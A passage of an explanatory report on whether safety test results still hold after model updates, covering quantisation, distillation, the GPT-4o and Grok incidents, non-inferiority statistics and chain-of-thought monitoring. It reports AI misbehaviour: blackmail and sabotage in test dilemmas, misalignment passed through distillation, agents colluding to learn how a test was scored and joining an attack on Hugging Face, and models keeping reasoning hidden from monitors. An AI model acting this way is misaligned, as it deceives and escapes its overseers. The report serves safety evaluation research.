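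Safety properties can survive further training too. In *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Anthropic trained a small Claude model on documents about the company's constitution, its statement of how Claude should act, and then put it through reinforcement learning. The improvement from the documents lasted throughout this later training, and the final model behaved better than one trained without them. However, the reinforcement learning was aimed at harmlessness, so an update that rewards a model for closing sales or finishing code quickly would be a harder test.

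### Quantised and distilled copies

Evidence is mixed on whether quantisation, an apparently mild update that rounds a model's weights without further training, preserves safety. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) examined 51 combinations of six small models and various formats to see whether copies that still write well also still refuse harmful requests. In ten cases, output quality held up or improved while refusals fell by 11 to 68 percentage points. The largest drop was in a one-billion-parameter Llama model compressed to 4 bits per weight with GPTQ, a common method, even though its main quality score rose by 8 points.

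None of the ten cases involved a format that keeps about five or more bits per weight, and refusals in those formats changed by less than three points. A developer that compresses this lightly therefore has some basis for reusing its old refusal results. For a developer that compresses to 4 bits, the number of bits alone is not enough to decide whether the old results still apply.

Kaya's experiments help to explain why. A rounded model differs from the original by a particular pattern of small errors, so Kaya compared real 4-bit copies of three small chat models with copies that had errors of the same size in a random or shuffled pattern. The study found two clear shifts in opposite directions:

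- Qwen2.5-3B became easier to lead astray. When Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant reply, the share of replies that an AI judge found harmful rose from 18.0% to 24.2%. Human labels put the increase higher still.
- Llama-3.2-3B became more cautious. It complied with 34.8% of a set of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), down from 45.0%. It also refused more harmless requests written in the same style.

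The random errors had an average effect close to zero, and reversing the sign of the real error reversed the shift, so the specific pattern of rounding changed refusal. A popular alternative format with slightly more bits per weight did not shift refusal in either model. A safety result for one 4-bit copy is therefore weak evidence about another 4-bit copy of the same model, even if the two files are about the same size.

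An average refusal rate can also stay almost the same while many individual responses change. *Cache quantisation* compresses the working memory that a model builds up during a conversation, without changing its weights. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026), Mistral-7B refused 35.6% of 320 harmful prompts normally and 33.4% with a 4-bit cache. But with the compressed cache, it answered 20.2% of the prompts it had refused before. Those figures imply that about 23 prompts went from refused to answered and about 16 from answered to refused. With a 2-bit cache, the refusal rate fell to 18.4%.

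Whether such flips matter depends on the safety argument. If the developer claims that the model refuses most harmful requests, the average is the right measure. If the argument depends on the model refusing one particular request, such as a recipe for a nerve agent, the developer has to test that request again. Kaya found that even 8-bit copies got a different label on 3% to 10% of prompts, although their overall rates did not change significantly.

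*The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) includes a quantised copy of a model that was already unsafe. Meditron-7B, a medical model, refused only 10.2% of harmful medical requests at full precision and 7.3% at 4 bits. Across the study's five models, the differences between models were larger than any change caused by quantisation.

Most of these experiments used models of about 1 to 9 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial systems. Larger models may be more stable, and *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) cites earlier work that found them more consistent across quantisation methods. Developers can also restore a fine-tuned model's safety while quantising it. *Q-realign* (2026) presents a method for this that reduced the average harmful score to 7.64%, about five percentage points lower than the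 best competing method.

Distillation poses a different problem because a student model can pick up traits that are not visible in its training data. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud and colleagues (2025) gave a teacher model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it write number sequences. A student trained on those numbers became fonder of owls. Misalignment passed from teacher to student in the same way, even after the researchers filtered the data. The effect did not appear when teacher and student came from different base models. A developer that distils one member of a model family into another may therefore pass on a fault that it missed in the teacher, and reading the training data will not reveal it.

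### GPT-4o: a fine-tune that passed its tests

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT. The update had passed OpenAI's tests, but it made the model noticeably more sycophantic, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

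OpenAI had combined several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial when tested alone. One change added a reinforcement learning reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings probably made the sycophancy worse, since people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them.

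The automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, and OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy. It also tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the results of the automated tests and the user trial instead.

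The user trial was poorly suited to catching a model that had learned to win approval by agreeing with people. OpenAI judges these trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same signal it had just added to training, so that model would do well on those ratings.

The rollout ended on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm. On Monday it began moving users back to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The company has since written that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch". It has also added sycophancy tests to its launch process and committed to blocking a release over behaviour problems even when the metrics look good.

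Running more tests before the update would have helped only if one of them had measured sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed that risk for some time but had not made it a launch test. Being able to return to a familiar earlier version limited the damage. Incremental updates offer this advantage only if the developer controls the servers, because a company that publishes a model's weights cannot recall the copies.

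### Grok: a change of instructions

At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025, xAI updated code that supplied instructions to the Grok account on the social network X, without any new training. Grok then praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and posted antisemitic replies, some of them unprompted. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that the update had brought back old instructions by mistake. They were live for 16 hours before xAI temporarily disabled the bot.

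xAI experimented with the instructions to find the cause and blamed a few lines. They told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. In a thread that already contained hate speech, the last two amounted to an order to join in.

Some outside accounts put more weight on another change. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reported that xAI had updated its published instructions over the 4 July weekend to tell Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) described a further instruction to assume that media viewpoints are biased. On either account, a few sentences changed how the system behaved in public.

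In a letter published by Senator John Hickenlooper's office (2025), lawmakers asked xAI what safety testing it completes before updates to Grok go live. Lily Lim, xAI's head of legal affairs, said in reply to a letter from members of the House that the company conducts "extensive evaluations" before any update, according to Jewish Insider. Lim did not explain how the faulty instructions had got past those evaluations, but said that xAI had since added more tests before release.

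Lim also said that the model's parameters, training data and fine-tuning had not changed, and that other services using the same model were unaffected. If so, every test of the model by itself would have given the same result on 8 July as on 6 July. The old evidence about the weights was still correct, but it did not cover the instructions. A developer can fill this gap by testing the complete product after any change to its instructions, however small it looks in the code.

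### Training on the test

An improved score after an update is weaker evidence of safety if the developer trained the model on cases that resemble the test. Kutasov and colleagues measured how much weaker, using tests that put Claude in fictional dilemmas where it could reach its goal by blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of these dilemmas.

The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well, which reduced the rate to 15%. Rewriting the responses so that the assistant explained its ethical reasoning reduced it to about 3%, and enlarging that training set lowered it to about 1%. Training on dilemmas like those in the test did not produce a matching improvement on a separate automated audit, which tests for bad behaviour in a wider range of situations, so the low test score was no longer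 strong evidence of how the model behaved elsewhere.

A different training set worked better. In its examples, a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks the assistant for advice, so the assistant never has to act in a dilemma itself. Training on 3 million tokens of this material produced the same test score as 85 million tokens of test-like cases, and the resulting model also did best on the separate audit. Training can therefore improve behaviour generally, but the original test could not distinguish this model from the one trained on test-like cases.

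Two models Anthropic had released, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, had received some of the test-like training. Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate near zero, but in situations far from its training it still misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

A test becomes less useful for comparing two versions of a model each time someone uses it to guide training. Developers can address this by keeping some tests from the people who train the model and recording which tests influenced the update. Outside evaluators can keep these tests secret more credibly than the developer can, but they need to replace them once the contents become known.

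### Showing that an update is no worse

A comparison that finds no significant difference between two versions may have been too small to detect one. On ODCV-Bench, Kimi K2's violation rate rose by 1.2 points, but the data are also compatible with a rise of 15.0 points. A non-inferiority test addresses this problem by treating the new version as unacceptably worse until the data show otherwise.

Let p₀ be the old version's true violation rate, p₁ the new version's, and m the largest increase that the decision-maker will accept. The developer runs n trials on each version and observes the rates q₀ and q₁. The update passes if

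q₁ − q₀ + 1.645 × √([q₀(1 − q₀) + q₁(1 − q₁)] / n) < m.

The square root measures the uncertainty in the observed difference. The factor 1.645 sets the one-sided error rate at 5%, so a version that is really worse by the full margin m has a 5% chance of passing.

The test also needs enough trials to pass a good update. Statisticians call the chance of doing so the test's power. For 80% power, the number of trials per version is

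n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / m².

Suppose that both versions violate a rule in 2% of trials and that the margin is one percentage point. Then n = 6.18 × 0.0392 / 0.0001, or about 2,400 trials for each version. Each version would produce about 48 violations, and the update would pass if it produced at most about eight more violations than the old version.

By this standard, few updates in ODCV-Bench clearly pass. With a margin of five points, and using the upper ends of the published intervals, only Claude Opus, MiniMax and Gemini Pro do. GLM and the large Qwen model do not, even though their measured rates fell. Kaya's study applied a similar rule to quantised copies, requiring the interval for the change to lie within five points of zero. With the AI judge's labels, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B met this rule in the test where Kaya supplied the start of the reply. With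 human labels, which covered fewer replies, the intervals were too wide for either model to pass.

The number of trials rises steeply as the standard becomes stricter. Halving the margin to half a point takes about 9,700 trials per version. A violation rate of 0.1% with a margin of 0.05 points takes about 49,000. Such numbers are feasible for automated tests of short replies, but hard to reach for agent tasks that run for hours or for red teaming by human experts. For the rarest and most severe harms, nobody can run enough trials, so the developer has to argue from capabilities or safeguards instead.

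The trials must also be independent. Sixty rewordings of each of 40 scenarios would make 2,400 runs, but a model that cheats in one wording will probably cheat in many of the others. Li and colleagues allow for this by treating each scenario, with both of its wordings, as one unit in their statistics. Giving both versions of the model the same prompts can reduce the number of trials needed. If the two versions get different labels on only 1% of prompts, about 620 matched pairs would be enough for the example above.

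Safe updates will sometimes fail. If a developer runs ten independent tests of this kind, each with 80% power, an update that changed nothing would pass all ten only about 11% of the time. Raising the power of each test to 99% would bring that to about 90%, but would require about 6,200 trials per version for each test. A developer that doesn't run the extra trials will face frequent false alarms and may get into the habit of explaining them away.

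The choice of m is part of the safety standard because it determines how much worse a release may be. Even an m of one percentage point allows 50% more violations when the baseline rate is 2%.

### How small losses add up

If a developer compares each release only with the one before it, violation rates can creep up just as training compute can. After k updates, the rule guarantees only that

pₖ < p₀ + km.

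If a release counts as no worse than its predecessor when its violation rate is at most one percentage point higher, small increases can add up. Starting from 2%, ten updates that each use the full margin would raise the rate to 12%, six times the original rate. Medical devices can drift in a similar way when regulators clear each new device by comparing it with an earlier one.

The 12% figure is the maximum the margins allow, not a forecast. An update that is worse by a full percentage point has only a 5% chance of passing a properly run test, so ten such updates are very unlikely to all pass. Smaller losses are harder to catch. In the example with 2,400 trials, an update that raises the true rate from 2.0% to 2.3% would pass about half the time. If it failed, the developer might make a minor change and test again.

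The solution is to compare every release with the original model. If each release has to stay within one point of that model, the tenth must have a rate below 3%, just like the first. The developer has to keep the original model available and retest it whenever the test or the grader changes. Otherwise the scores stop being comparable, as they did across Google DeepMind's model cards.

Instead of comparing versions, a developer can require every release to stay below a fixed violation rate, such as 3%. By the same approximation, this takes only about 1,200 trials, because there is no old model to test. But a fixed limit is reliable only if the test measures the true rate accurately. If a lenient grader misses half of all violations, models with up to twice the permitted rate would pass. A comparison would still show which version is worse, because the grader misses half the violations in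 both. For a series of small updates, a developer can use both checks. After a large change in design, the old test may no longer measure the same thing, in which case neither check would be very informative.

### Updates with a mathematical guarantee

Instead of testing each update, a developer might prove in advance that a whole range of updates is safe. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, developed a method for doing this. They look for a region around the model's current weights in which every possible setting meets a stated requirement. If T is the region, θ a setting of the weights and L(θ) the expected failure rate on a given task, the condition is

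L(θ) ≤ d for every θ in T,

where d is the highest failure rate allowed. In the simplest version, the region is a box that gives each weight a lower and an upper limit. The method calculates the worst output that any weights within the limits could produce, and then makes the box as large as it can without breaking the requirement. Afterwards the developer can train on any data with any algorithm. If a weight leaves its range, the software moves it back to the nearest limit.

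The guarantee applies to a distribution of inputs, but the developer has only a sample from it, so the requirement needs a safety margin. With N examples and a failure rate between 0 and 1, a margin of √(ln 20 / 2N) gives 95% confidence. For 1,000 examples, that is about 3.9 percentage points.

So far the method works on small networks. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues certified all the weights of a classifier of handwritten digits, which had two convolutional layers of eight channels each and one further layer. For a larger image network, ResNet18, they certified only the classifier at the end and left the rest frozen. For language models, they used frozen embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text) from OpenAI, Alibaba and other companies, and certified a single layer that sorted the texts into categories such as hate speech. They did not certify changes to a language model's own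 weights or to the text it writes.

The method is hard to scale up mainly because the worst-case calculation becomes less precise as a network gets deeper and wider. The permitted ranges then shrink, especially in the early layers, until those layers are effectively frozen and the model can learn little new. The researchers note that the method can in principle work on a model of any size, but useful guarantees for large models require careful design.

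The developer also has to write the requirement as a score that a computer can calculate for each example. That is easy for accuracy on labelled texts and much harder for sycophancy. Limits on the weights also would not have prevented the Grok incident, because the weights did not change. For now, the method suits a company that retrains a small content filter every week and wants to be sure the filter still catches what it caught before.

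## How new architectures, training methods and scaffolds affect existing tests

A test compares two versions of a model fairly only if its results mean the same thing for both. This is usually true after a small update. But after a change of architecture, training method or scaffold, the test may measure something different, no longer bring out the system's full capability, or miss a kind of behaviour that earlier systems lacked.

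The same test can measure different things in different models. In a protein test that OpenAI has retired, the model received five candidate proteins and had to work out which would bind to a target, without knowing how many would. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), some interim models inferred the number from the name of a software setting, which contained the phrase "single_true". If a model inspects its surroundings, its score reflects skill at finding clues as well as knowledge of biochemistry.

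Refusals can hide a model's capability, just as poor prompting can. GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 63.3% on a 60-question test of practical laboratory knowledge, where the expert baseline is 80%. But it declined to answer many of the questions. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90.0%. The model's real ability probably lies between those figures, so it could be below or above the expert baseline.

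New behaviour is the hardest of these problems to anticipate. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents joined in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Before then, testers who ran agents one at a time had little reason to ask what a large group of them would do if they could communicate.

### Written and unwritten reasoning

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, called its chain of thought, before it answers or acts. Developers use monitors, usually other AI models, to read this text for signs of misbehaviour. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, give two reasons why this can work. Models cannot do some tasks without writing down their reasoning, and they tend to write it down on other tasks too. The first reason is stronger, because a model could lose the tendency.

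During one pass through a transformer, information moves only from the first layer to the last. The model then produces a token, which it reads in at the first layer on the next pass. Reasoning that takes more steps than one pass allows must therefore go through the written tokens. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares this to jotting down intermediate results in a hard maths problem.

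A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning may still miss things. The model could in principle use words in a private sense, although pretraining on human text makes it likely to use them as people do. The incriminating part of the reasoning might also be short enough to fit in a single forward pass, so the model would not need to write it down.

Some newer architectures weaken the necessity itself by letting the model pass its internal state, a long list of numbers, back into its own layers. Let L be the number of layers. Ignoring the smaller steps within each layer, the longest stretch of reasoning that leaves no written trace is about

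- L steps in an ordinary transformer,
- rL steps in a looped transformer that runs its layers r times before each token,
- nL steps in a model that hands its full internal state from each token to the next for n tokens.

An ordinary model with 60 layers takes 60 steps, and one that loops through its layers twice takes 120. A 60-layer model that carried its state across 10,000 tokens could take 600,000 steps. People call both the looping and the state-carrying designs "recurrent", but they pose very different problems for a monitor.

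Less readable reasoning can make a model look safer than it is. Suppose a model reasons about breaking a rule in 2% of its runs, and a monitor that reads its reasoning detects this in 90% of those cases. The monitor then flags 1.8% of all runs. If a new model reasons about breaking the rule in 3% of its runs, but its reasoning is harder to read and the monitor detects only 45% of those cases, the monitor flags 1.35% of all runs. The new model gets a better score even though it reasons about breaking the rule more often.

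OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced 13 evaluations and found that most leading reasoning models were fairly easy to monitor. In almost every setting, reading their reasoning worked much better than reading only their actions and answers. Nine months later, OpenAI reported that Astra was harder to monitor through its reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra wrote less reasoning, sometimes almost none, and often left out the evidence that a monitor needed. Most of the gap closed when the two models' reasoning was equally long, but in some tests Astra still gave a plausible explanation that omitted what had influenced its answer.

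The UK AI Security Institute tested how well Astra could do maths without writing anything down. The score is the time a human would need for problems that the model solves half the time. OpenAI reports scores of 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for Sol. The institute cautioned that Astra's figure may be too high because the model could have seen some of the problems in training.

Astra is also better than Sol at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. In one set of tests, the user tells the model to follow an arbitrary rule in its reasoning, such as alternating capital and small letters. When the reasoning was about 1,000 tokens long, Astra complied in 60.9% of cases and Sol in 16.1%. A model with this ability might be able to keep incriminating thoughts out of its text. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide complex reasoning inside innocent-looking text, which suggests that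 long and difficult plans would still leave some evidence in the text.

### Measuring hidden depth

A developer can use a model's design to estimate the most reasoning the model can do without writing it down. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation a model can do without passing through a step that people can interpret. Deciding which steps people can interpret is the difficult part.

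Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, propose a rule for this. A step counts as readable if it meets three conditions:

- The model originally learned to produce human-understandable material there, such as text, code or images.
- The step can output only tokens whose meanings come from that training.
- The developer has not since modified the model to treat those tokens as some other type of data, such as a code for its internal states.

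A developer can apply this rule before training begins, when there is no finished model to test. A large planned increase in depth would be an early warning that existing evidence from reading a model's reasoning will not apply to the new model. Sheffield and colleagues found that, across open-weight models, depth closely follows the number of layers and has grown slowly in recent years. Depth could be far greater in models that carry their full internal state from token to token.

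Another recommendation is that developers disclose when they distil a model from a much deeper one. The distilled model could inherit skills it would probably not have learned by itself, such as hiding messages in its reasoning. An update with a familiar architecture could therefore pick up a problem from a model with a novel one.

Low depth is weaker evidence of safety than high depth is of danger. Ordinary reinforcement learning can make a model's reasoning illegible without changing its depth. Low depth also limits how long a hidden computation can be, but not what a model can achieve within that length. Sheffield and colleagues quote OpenAI's chief scientist, who said the depth of Astra is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Yet Astra's result on unwritten maths was more than eight times Sol's. If that result is roughly right, most of the gain must have come from something other than depth.

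### Diffusion and recurrent models

Diffusion language models drop the usual practice of writing one token after another. DiffusionGemma, which Google DeepMind based on its Gemma 4 model, starts with a block of random tokens and revises the whole block up to 48 times. Between revisions it passes along both the current draft and a set of vectors (lists of numbers) that people cannot read directly. Its hidden depth therefore depends on whether these intermediate states count as readable, as Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, calculated:

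| Model | What counts as readable | Upper limit on hidden depth | Relative to Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | Every written token | 21,235 | 1 |
| DiffusionGemma | The finished text only | 608,016 | 28.6 |
| DiffusionGemma | The finished text and the states between revisions | 23,571 | 1.1 |

To test which figure was more accurate, the researchers replaced each vector with a version that kept only the eight most likely tokens for that position. The model did as well as before on coding, maths and science tests, so it had not needed anything else in the vectors. The more likely tokens were mostly guesses at the final word or its neighbours. This supports the lower figure, though many of the other tokens had no obvious meaning.

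Engels and colleagues then adapted OpenAI's monitorability tests to the new design and found DiffusionGemma about as easy to monitor as Gemma 4. They also found that, unlike an ordinary model, it can reason out of order, and later words in the block can influence earlier ones. The finished text contains no record of this, so a monitor that reads only that text would miss it.

The reassuring result applies to DiffusionGemma and not to diffusion models in general, because DiffusionGemma's design pushes the vectors towards those that represent actual words. The researchers warn that a different design, or a lot of reinforcement learning, could make the intermediate states much harder to read.

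Almost all the evidence on recurrence in a leading system comes from Astra. Two days before Astra's release, the news site The Information reported that it was a looped transformer. Safety researchers were alarmed, as Kahn (2026) described in the Fortune article *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*. Some of them softened their view after OpenAI said that the model's depth was still close to GPT-4's.

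OpenAI's staff deny that looping caused most of the fall in monitorability. *Astra is hard to monitor* (2026) quotes Tomek Korbak, then a researcher at OpenAI, who attributed the fall to a jump in intelligence. The blog post's author doubts that this is the whole explanation. Based on the trend in general capability, the author would have expected Astra to manage maths problems of 5 to 9 minutes without writing out its reasoning, well short of the 30.9 minutes it reached. Contamination, looping or an unannounced change in training could account for some of the difference.

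*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues, 2026), a later OpenAI study, supports a mixed explanation. It found that some architecture changes improve unwritten reasoning, as does better pretraining. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over its reasoning.

In *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist wrote that the company's ability to rely on reading its models' reasoning is "progressively diminishing". Models now mix their reasoning with messages and tool use that developers have to supervise, they are better at managing their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing out their reasoning. A conventional transformer could develop all three problems, so a developer that checked how readable its models' reasoning was only after a change of architecture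 would miss much of the decline.

### Reusing interpretability tools

If a model's reasoning becomes harder to read, a developer can try to examine its internal activity instead. One common tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to recognise a pattern in that activity, such as one that accompanies false statements. A probe trained on one network will not usually work on another, because separately pretrained networks arrange their internal activity differently and may not have the same number of values per layer. The developer can reuse the method and the labelled examples but must retrain the probe.

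After fine-tuning, the old probe may still work because most of the network is the same. The developer needs to check this on examples from the new version, since a probe that has stopped working may simply not flag any problems.

Some tools still work after a bigger change to a model. Engels and colleagues read DiffusionGemma's intermediate states with the logit lens, a 2020 method that translates an internal state into the words it is closest to predicting. It worked partly because DiffusionGemma had kept Gemma 4's underlying transformer and built its vectors from word representations. But the lens shows only one state at a time, so the researchers needed new case studies to understand how the model moved from one state to the next. They describe the results as initial evidence.

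Retraining also doesn't solve the problem of unfamiliar behaviour, because a probe learns from labelled examples and nobody can label a kind of misconduct that no one has seen. Pachocki hopes to combine reading a model's reasoning with monitors that have direct access to its internals. If a safety case depended on such monitors, the developer would have more work to do after every change of architecture.

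### Reasoning models

The shift to reasoning models in late 2024 shows how a new training method can affect forecasts and tests. Developers had relied on scaling laws, which use the amount of computation and data in pretraining to predict how well a model will fit its training text. Caputo (2025) argues in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that these laws made progress predictable enough for regulators to prepare for it.

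OpenAI trained o1, the best-known early reasoning model, by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. OpenAI reported that o1 averaged 74% on a 2024 qualifying exam for the US mathematics olympiad with one attempt per problem, compared with 12% for GPT-4o. A forecast based only on pretraining would have missed this gain.

Caputo also thought pretraining might be running out of data, but this part of the argument has not held up well. In 2026, Pachocki listed better pretraining among the reasons OpenAI's models can do more without written reasoning. So pretraining still matters, but it no longer gives forecasters enough information on its own.

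Reasoning models also made test scores harder to interpret, because a score now depends on how long the model reasons. A test that allows only a short answer may show little of what the model can do. As models improved, some tests became too easy to be useful. For Astra, OpenAI retired two older cybersecurity tests for this reason.

Even findings about the training method can go out of date. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI reported that reasoning models struggled to control their written reasoning, and that further post-training made them worse at it. But according to *Astra is hard to monitor*, Korbak said that Astra's control had increased during reinforcement learning, which had not happened with previous models. A safety case that relied on the earlier finding would have been wrong about Astra within the year.

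### Memory and continual learning

A system that keeps learning after release stops matching the system that was tested. A test before release gives evidence about the system's initial weights and stored memory. A month later, a system with persistent memory has the same weights but different memory, and one that also updates its own weights differs in both.

Memory is easier to test because a developer can load saved memories into a test copy and run the old tests again. But every user's memories are different, so the developer has to choose a sample, and the most worrying combinations of memories may be too rare to appear in it.

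In the Hugging Face incident, stored information gave one agent knowledge that an agent in a fresh test would have had to discover. The agents shared a message board, and one that joined about ten hours after the board opened received a file of earlier findings from another agent, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Behaviour may also change during long tasks. The UK AI Security Institute had preliminary evidence that Astra's reasoning becomes less legible in later turns, but its main analysis of legibility covered only single turns.

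The limits of existing tests matter more for products that run continuously. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI added an appendix to Astra's system card about Dots, its always-on agents, which use the same model. Tests of Astra on short conversations provide little evidence of how an agent behaves after running for weeks.

With continual learning, every update to the weights is in effect a small fine-tune, with the same risk of side effects. If the system learns separately for each customer, a company with 10,000 customers could end up with 10,000 different models, and testing one would reveal little about a model that had learned something unusual. The developer could freeze the weights between scheduled tests, test a random sample of live copies, and keep an earlier version to return to. It could also keep the weights within provably safe limits, if methods for doing so come to work for large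 models.

### Gains from scaffolds and inference compute

A developer or user can make a model more capable without changing its weights. In *SWE-agent* (2024), Yang, Jimenez and colleagues tested GPT-4 Turbo on 300 real software problems, changing only the software around the model. It solved 2.7% of the problems when it was given the relevant files, 11.0% when it could use a command line, and 18.0% when it had a set of commands designed for language models. These figures are old, and GPT-4 Turbo is weak by current standards.

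Extra computation can have a similar effect. On the mathematics exam mentioned above, OpenAI raised o1's score from 74% to 83% by taking a vote among 64 answers. Choosing from 1,000 answers with a trained scoring model brought it to 93%.

Repeated attempts help most when it is easy to recognise success. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

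1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A model that completes a task only 2% of the time would succeed at least once about 21% of the time with 12 attempts and 64% with 50. This applies to writing a program, where the user can see whether it runs. It applies much less to a laboratory procedure, because the user may have no easy way to tell which of 50 answers is right. Real attempts are also not fully independent, since a model often repeats the same mistake.

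Developers differ in how much they report about elicitation. The Future of Life Institute checked documents from eight developers, mostly for models from 2025, against the elicitation requirements in the EU's code of practice. OpenAI reported 12 attempts per task in some cybersecurity tests, and Google DeepMind reported between 10 and 50. The institute found no mention of such methods from Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba, though some of them may have used these methods without reporting it.

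Thorough testing of a bare model covers every scaffold that someone could build on it only if the testers bring out at least as much ability as the best scaffold will. OpenAI tried various scaffolds and prompts with Astra, but calls the results a lower bound that longer runs or other scaffolds could exceed. How much a better scaffold could raise a score also varies by task. On one cybersecurity benchmark, Astra scored 100% at the lowest reasoning effort that OpenAI tried, which left no room for improvement, though OpenAI suspects that familiarity with the test material inflated the result.

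### Groups of agents

The July 2026 incident began with a test of individual agents. OpenAI gave cybersecurity tasks to tens of thousands of them, intending each to work alone. Some tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents given one often looked for a way to cheat.

About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate. According to METR, they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, and about 700 later joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be to learn how the test was scored. A few agents handed out work, and many of the others specialised. Some risked failing their own task to run experiments whose results would help the rest. METR concluded that the group reached milestones its members could not have reached alone.

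Tests of single agents can miss behaviour that is rare in one agent but likely to appear in a large group. Suppose that one agent in 1,000 would discover a way to contact the others. A tester who runs 300 separate trials has a 74% chance of never seeing this. Among 20,000 agents, about 20 would find a way, and they could then tell everyone else. After that the agents would no longer be independent, so multiplying a single agent's rate of misbehaviour by the number of agents would give the wrong answer. The group may also be more capable than any member, so single-agent tests can underestimate the system's capabilities.

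The incident is weaker evidence about released models than it seems from the numbers. Redwood Research, an AI safety group whose researcher joined the investigation, estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5% of the activity. Other models produced the rest, including an unreleased one that OpenAI describes as highly persistent. The investigation was also brief, with three people spending six days at OpenAI. They relied on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to analyse most of the material, and their data was missing some of the communication.

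The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. According to *Astra is hard to monitor*, investigator Ryan Greenblatt said that the inquiry had depended heavily on this reasoning and that hidden reasoning would have greatly undermined their work. Models with less readable reasoning would therefore make problems with groups of agents harder to investigate as well as harder to prevent.

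OpenAI has since built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. At Astra's launch, OpenAI reported that Sol did so in 48% of cases without OpenAI's usual safeguards, and Astra in none. This is a large improvement on a behaviour that contributed to the incident. To show that a large group of Astra agents would also stay within bounds, OpenAI would need to test groups that can communicate.

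### What outcome tests can still show

Many tests check only what a model produces or does, such as whether a program runs, whether an agent broke a rule, or whether an answer contains dangerous information. These tests don't depend on the model's internal workings, so they work on any architecture that can accept the task. For example, Engels and colleagues ran standard coding, maths and science benchmarks on DiffusionGemma.

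Monitoring can also rely on outcomes. Monitors that saw only actions and outputs did better on Astra than on Sol, and in OpenAI's sabotage tests, monitors that could see actions caught far more sabotage than those that saw only reasoning. OpenAI interprets the improvement on Astra cautiously. In one test, monitors did better on Astra partly because it was worse at hiding what it had done, and two other gains came largely from mistakes in monitoring Sol. A monitor that could see both reasoning and actions generally did worse on Astra than on Sol.

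When an outcome test is applied to a new kind of system, a success is easier to interpret than a failure. A system that writes a working program can do so, whatever its design. A failure may only show that the testers didn't elicit the ability well, and they have less experience of what brings out the abilities of a new kind of system.

Interpreting scores also depends on past experience. A developer may treat a low score on a written biology test as a sign that a model could not help a novice in a real laboratory. For a new architecture, the comparison with human experts is still valid, but written answers may no longer indicate how much practical help the model could give. OpenAI says laboratory studies could change its rating of Astra's biological capability.

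Outcome tests are less informative when nobody can tell why a model behaved well. It may have followed the rule because it would do so anywhere, or because it recognised the test. Korbak and colleagues point out that reading a model's reasoning can help testers notice when it recognises a test, and can also reveal software faults that make it fail for reasons unrelated to the behaviour being tested. Without readable reasoning, testers can still accurately measure a violation rate of 2% in the test, but the developer has less reason to expect the same rate in real use. Testers can partly make up for this by varying the scenarios and making them more realistic.

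## What a clean deployment record proves, for a model and for its successor

Real use avoids the problem of a model recognising a test. A developer may therefore treat months of operation without serious harm as good evidence that a model is safe. The strength of this evidence depends on how much use the model has had and how many harms the developer would have noticed. A developer that replaces the model also needs a reason to think the old record applies to the new one.

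### The rule of three

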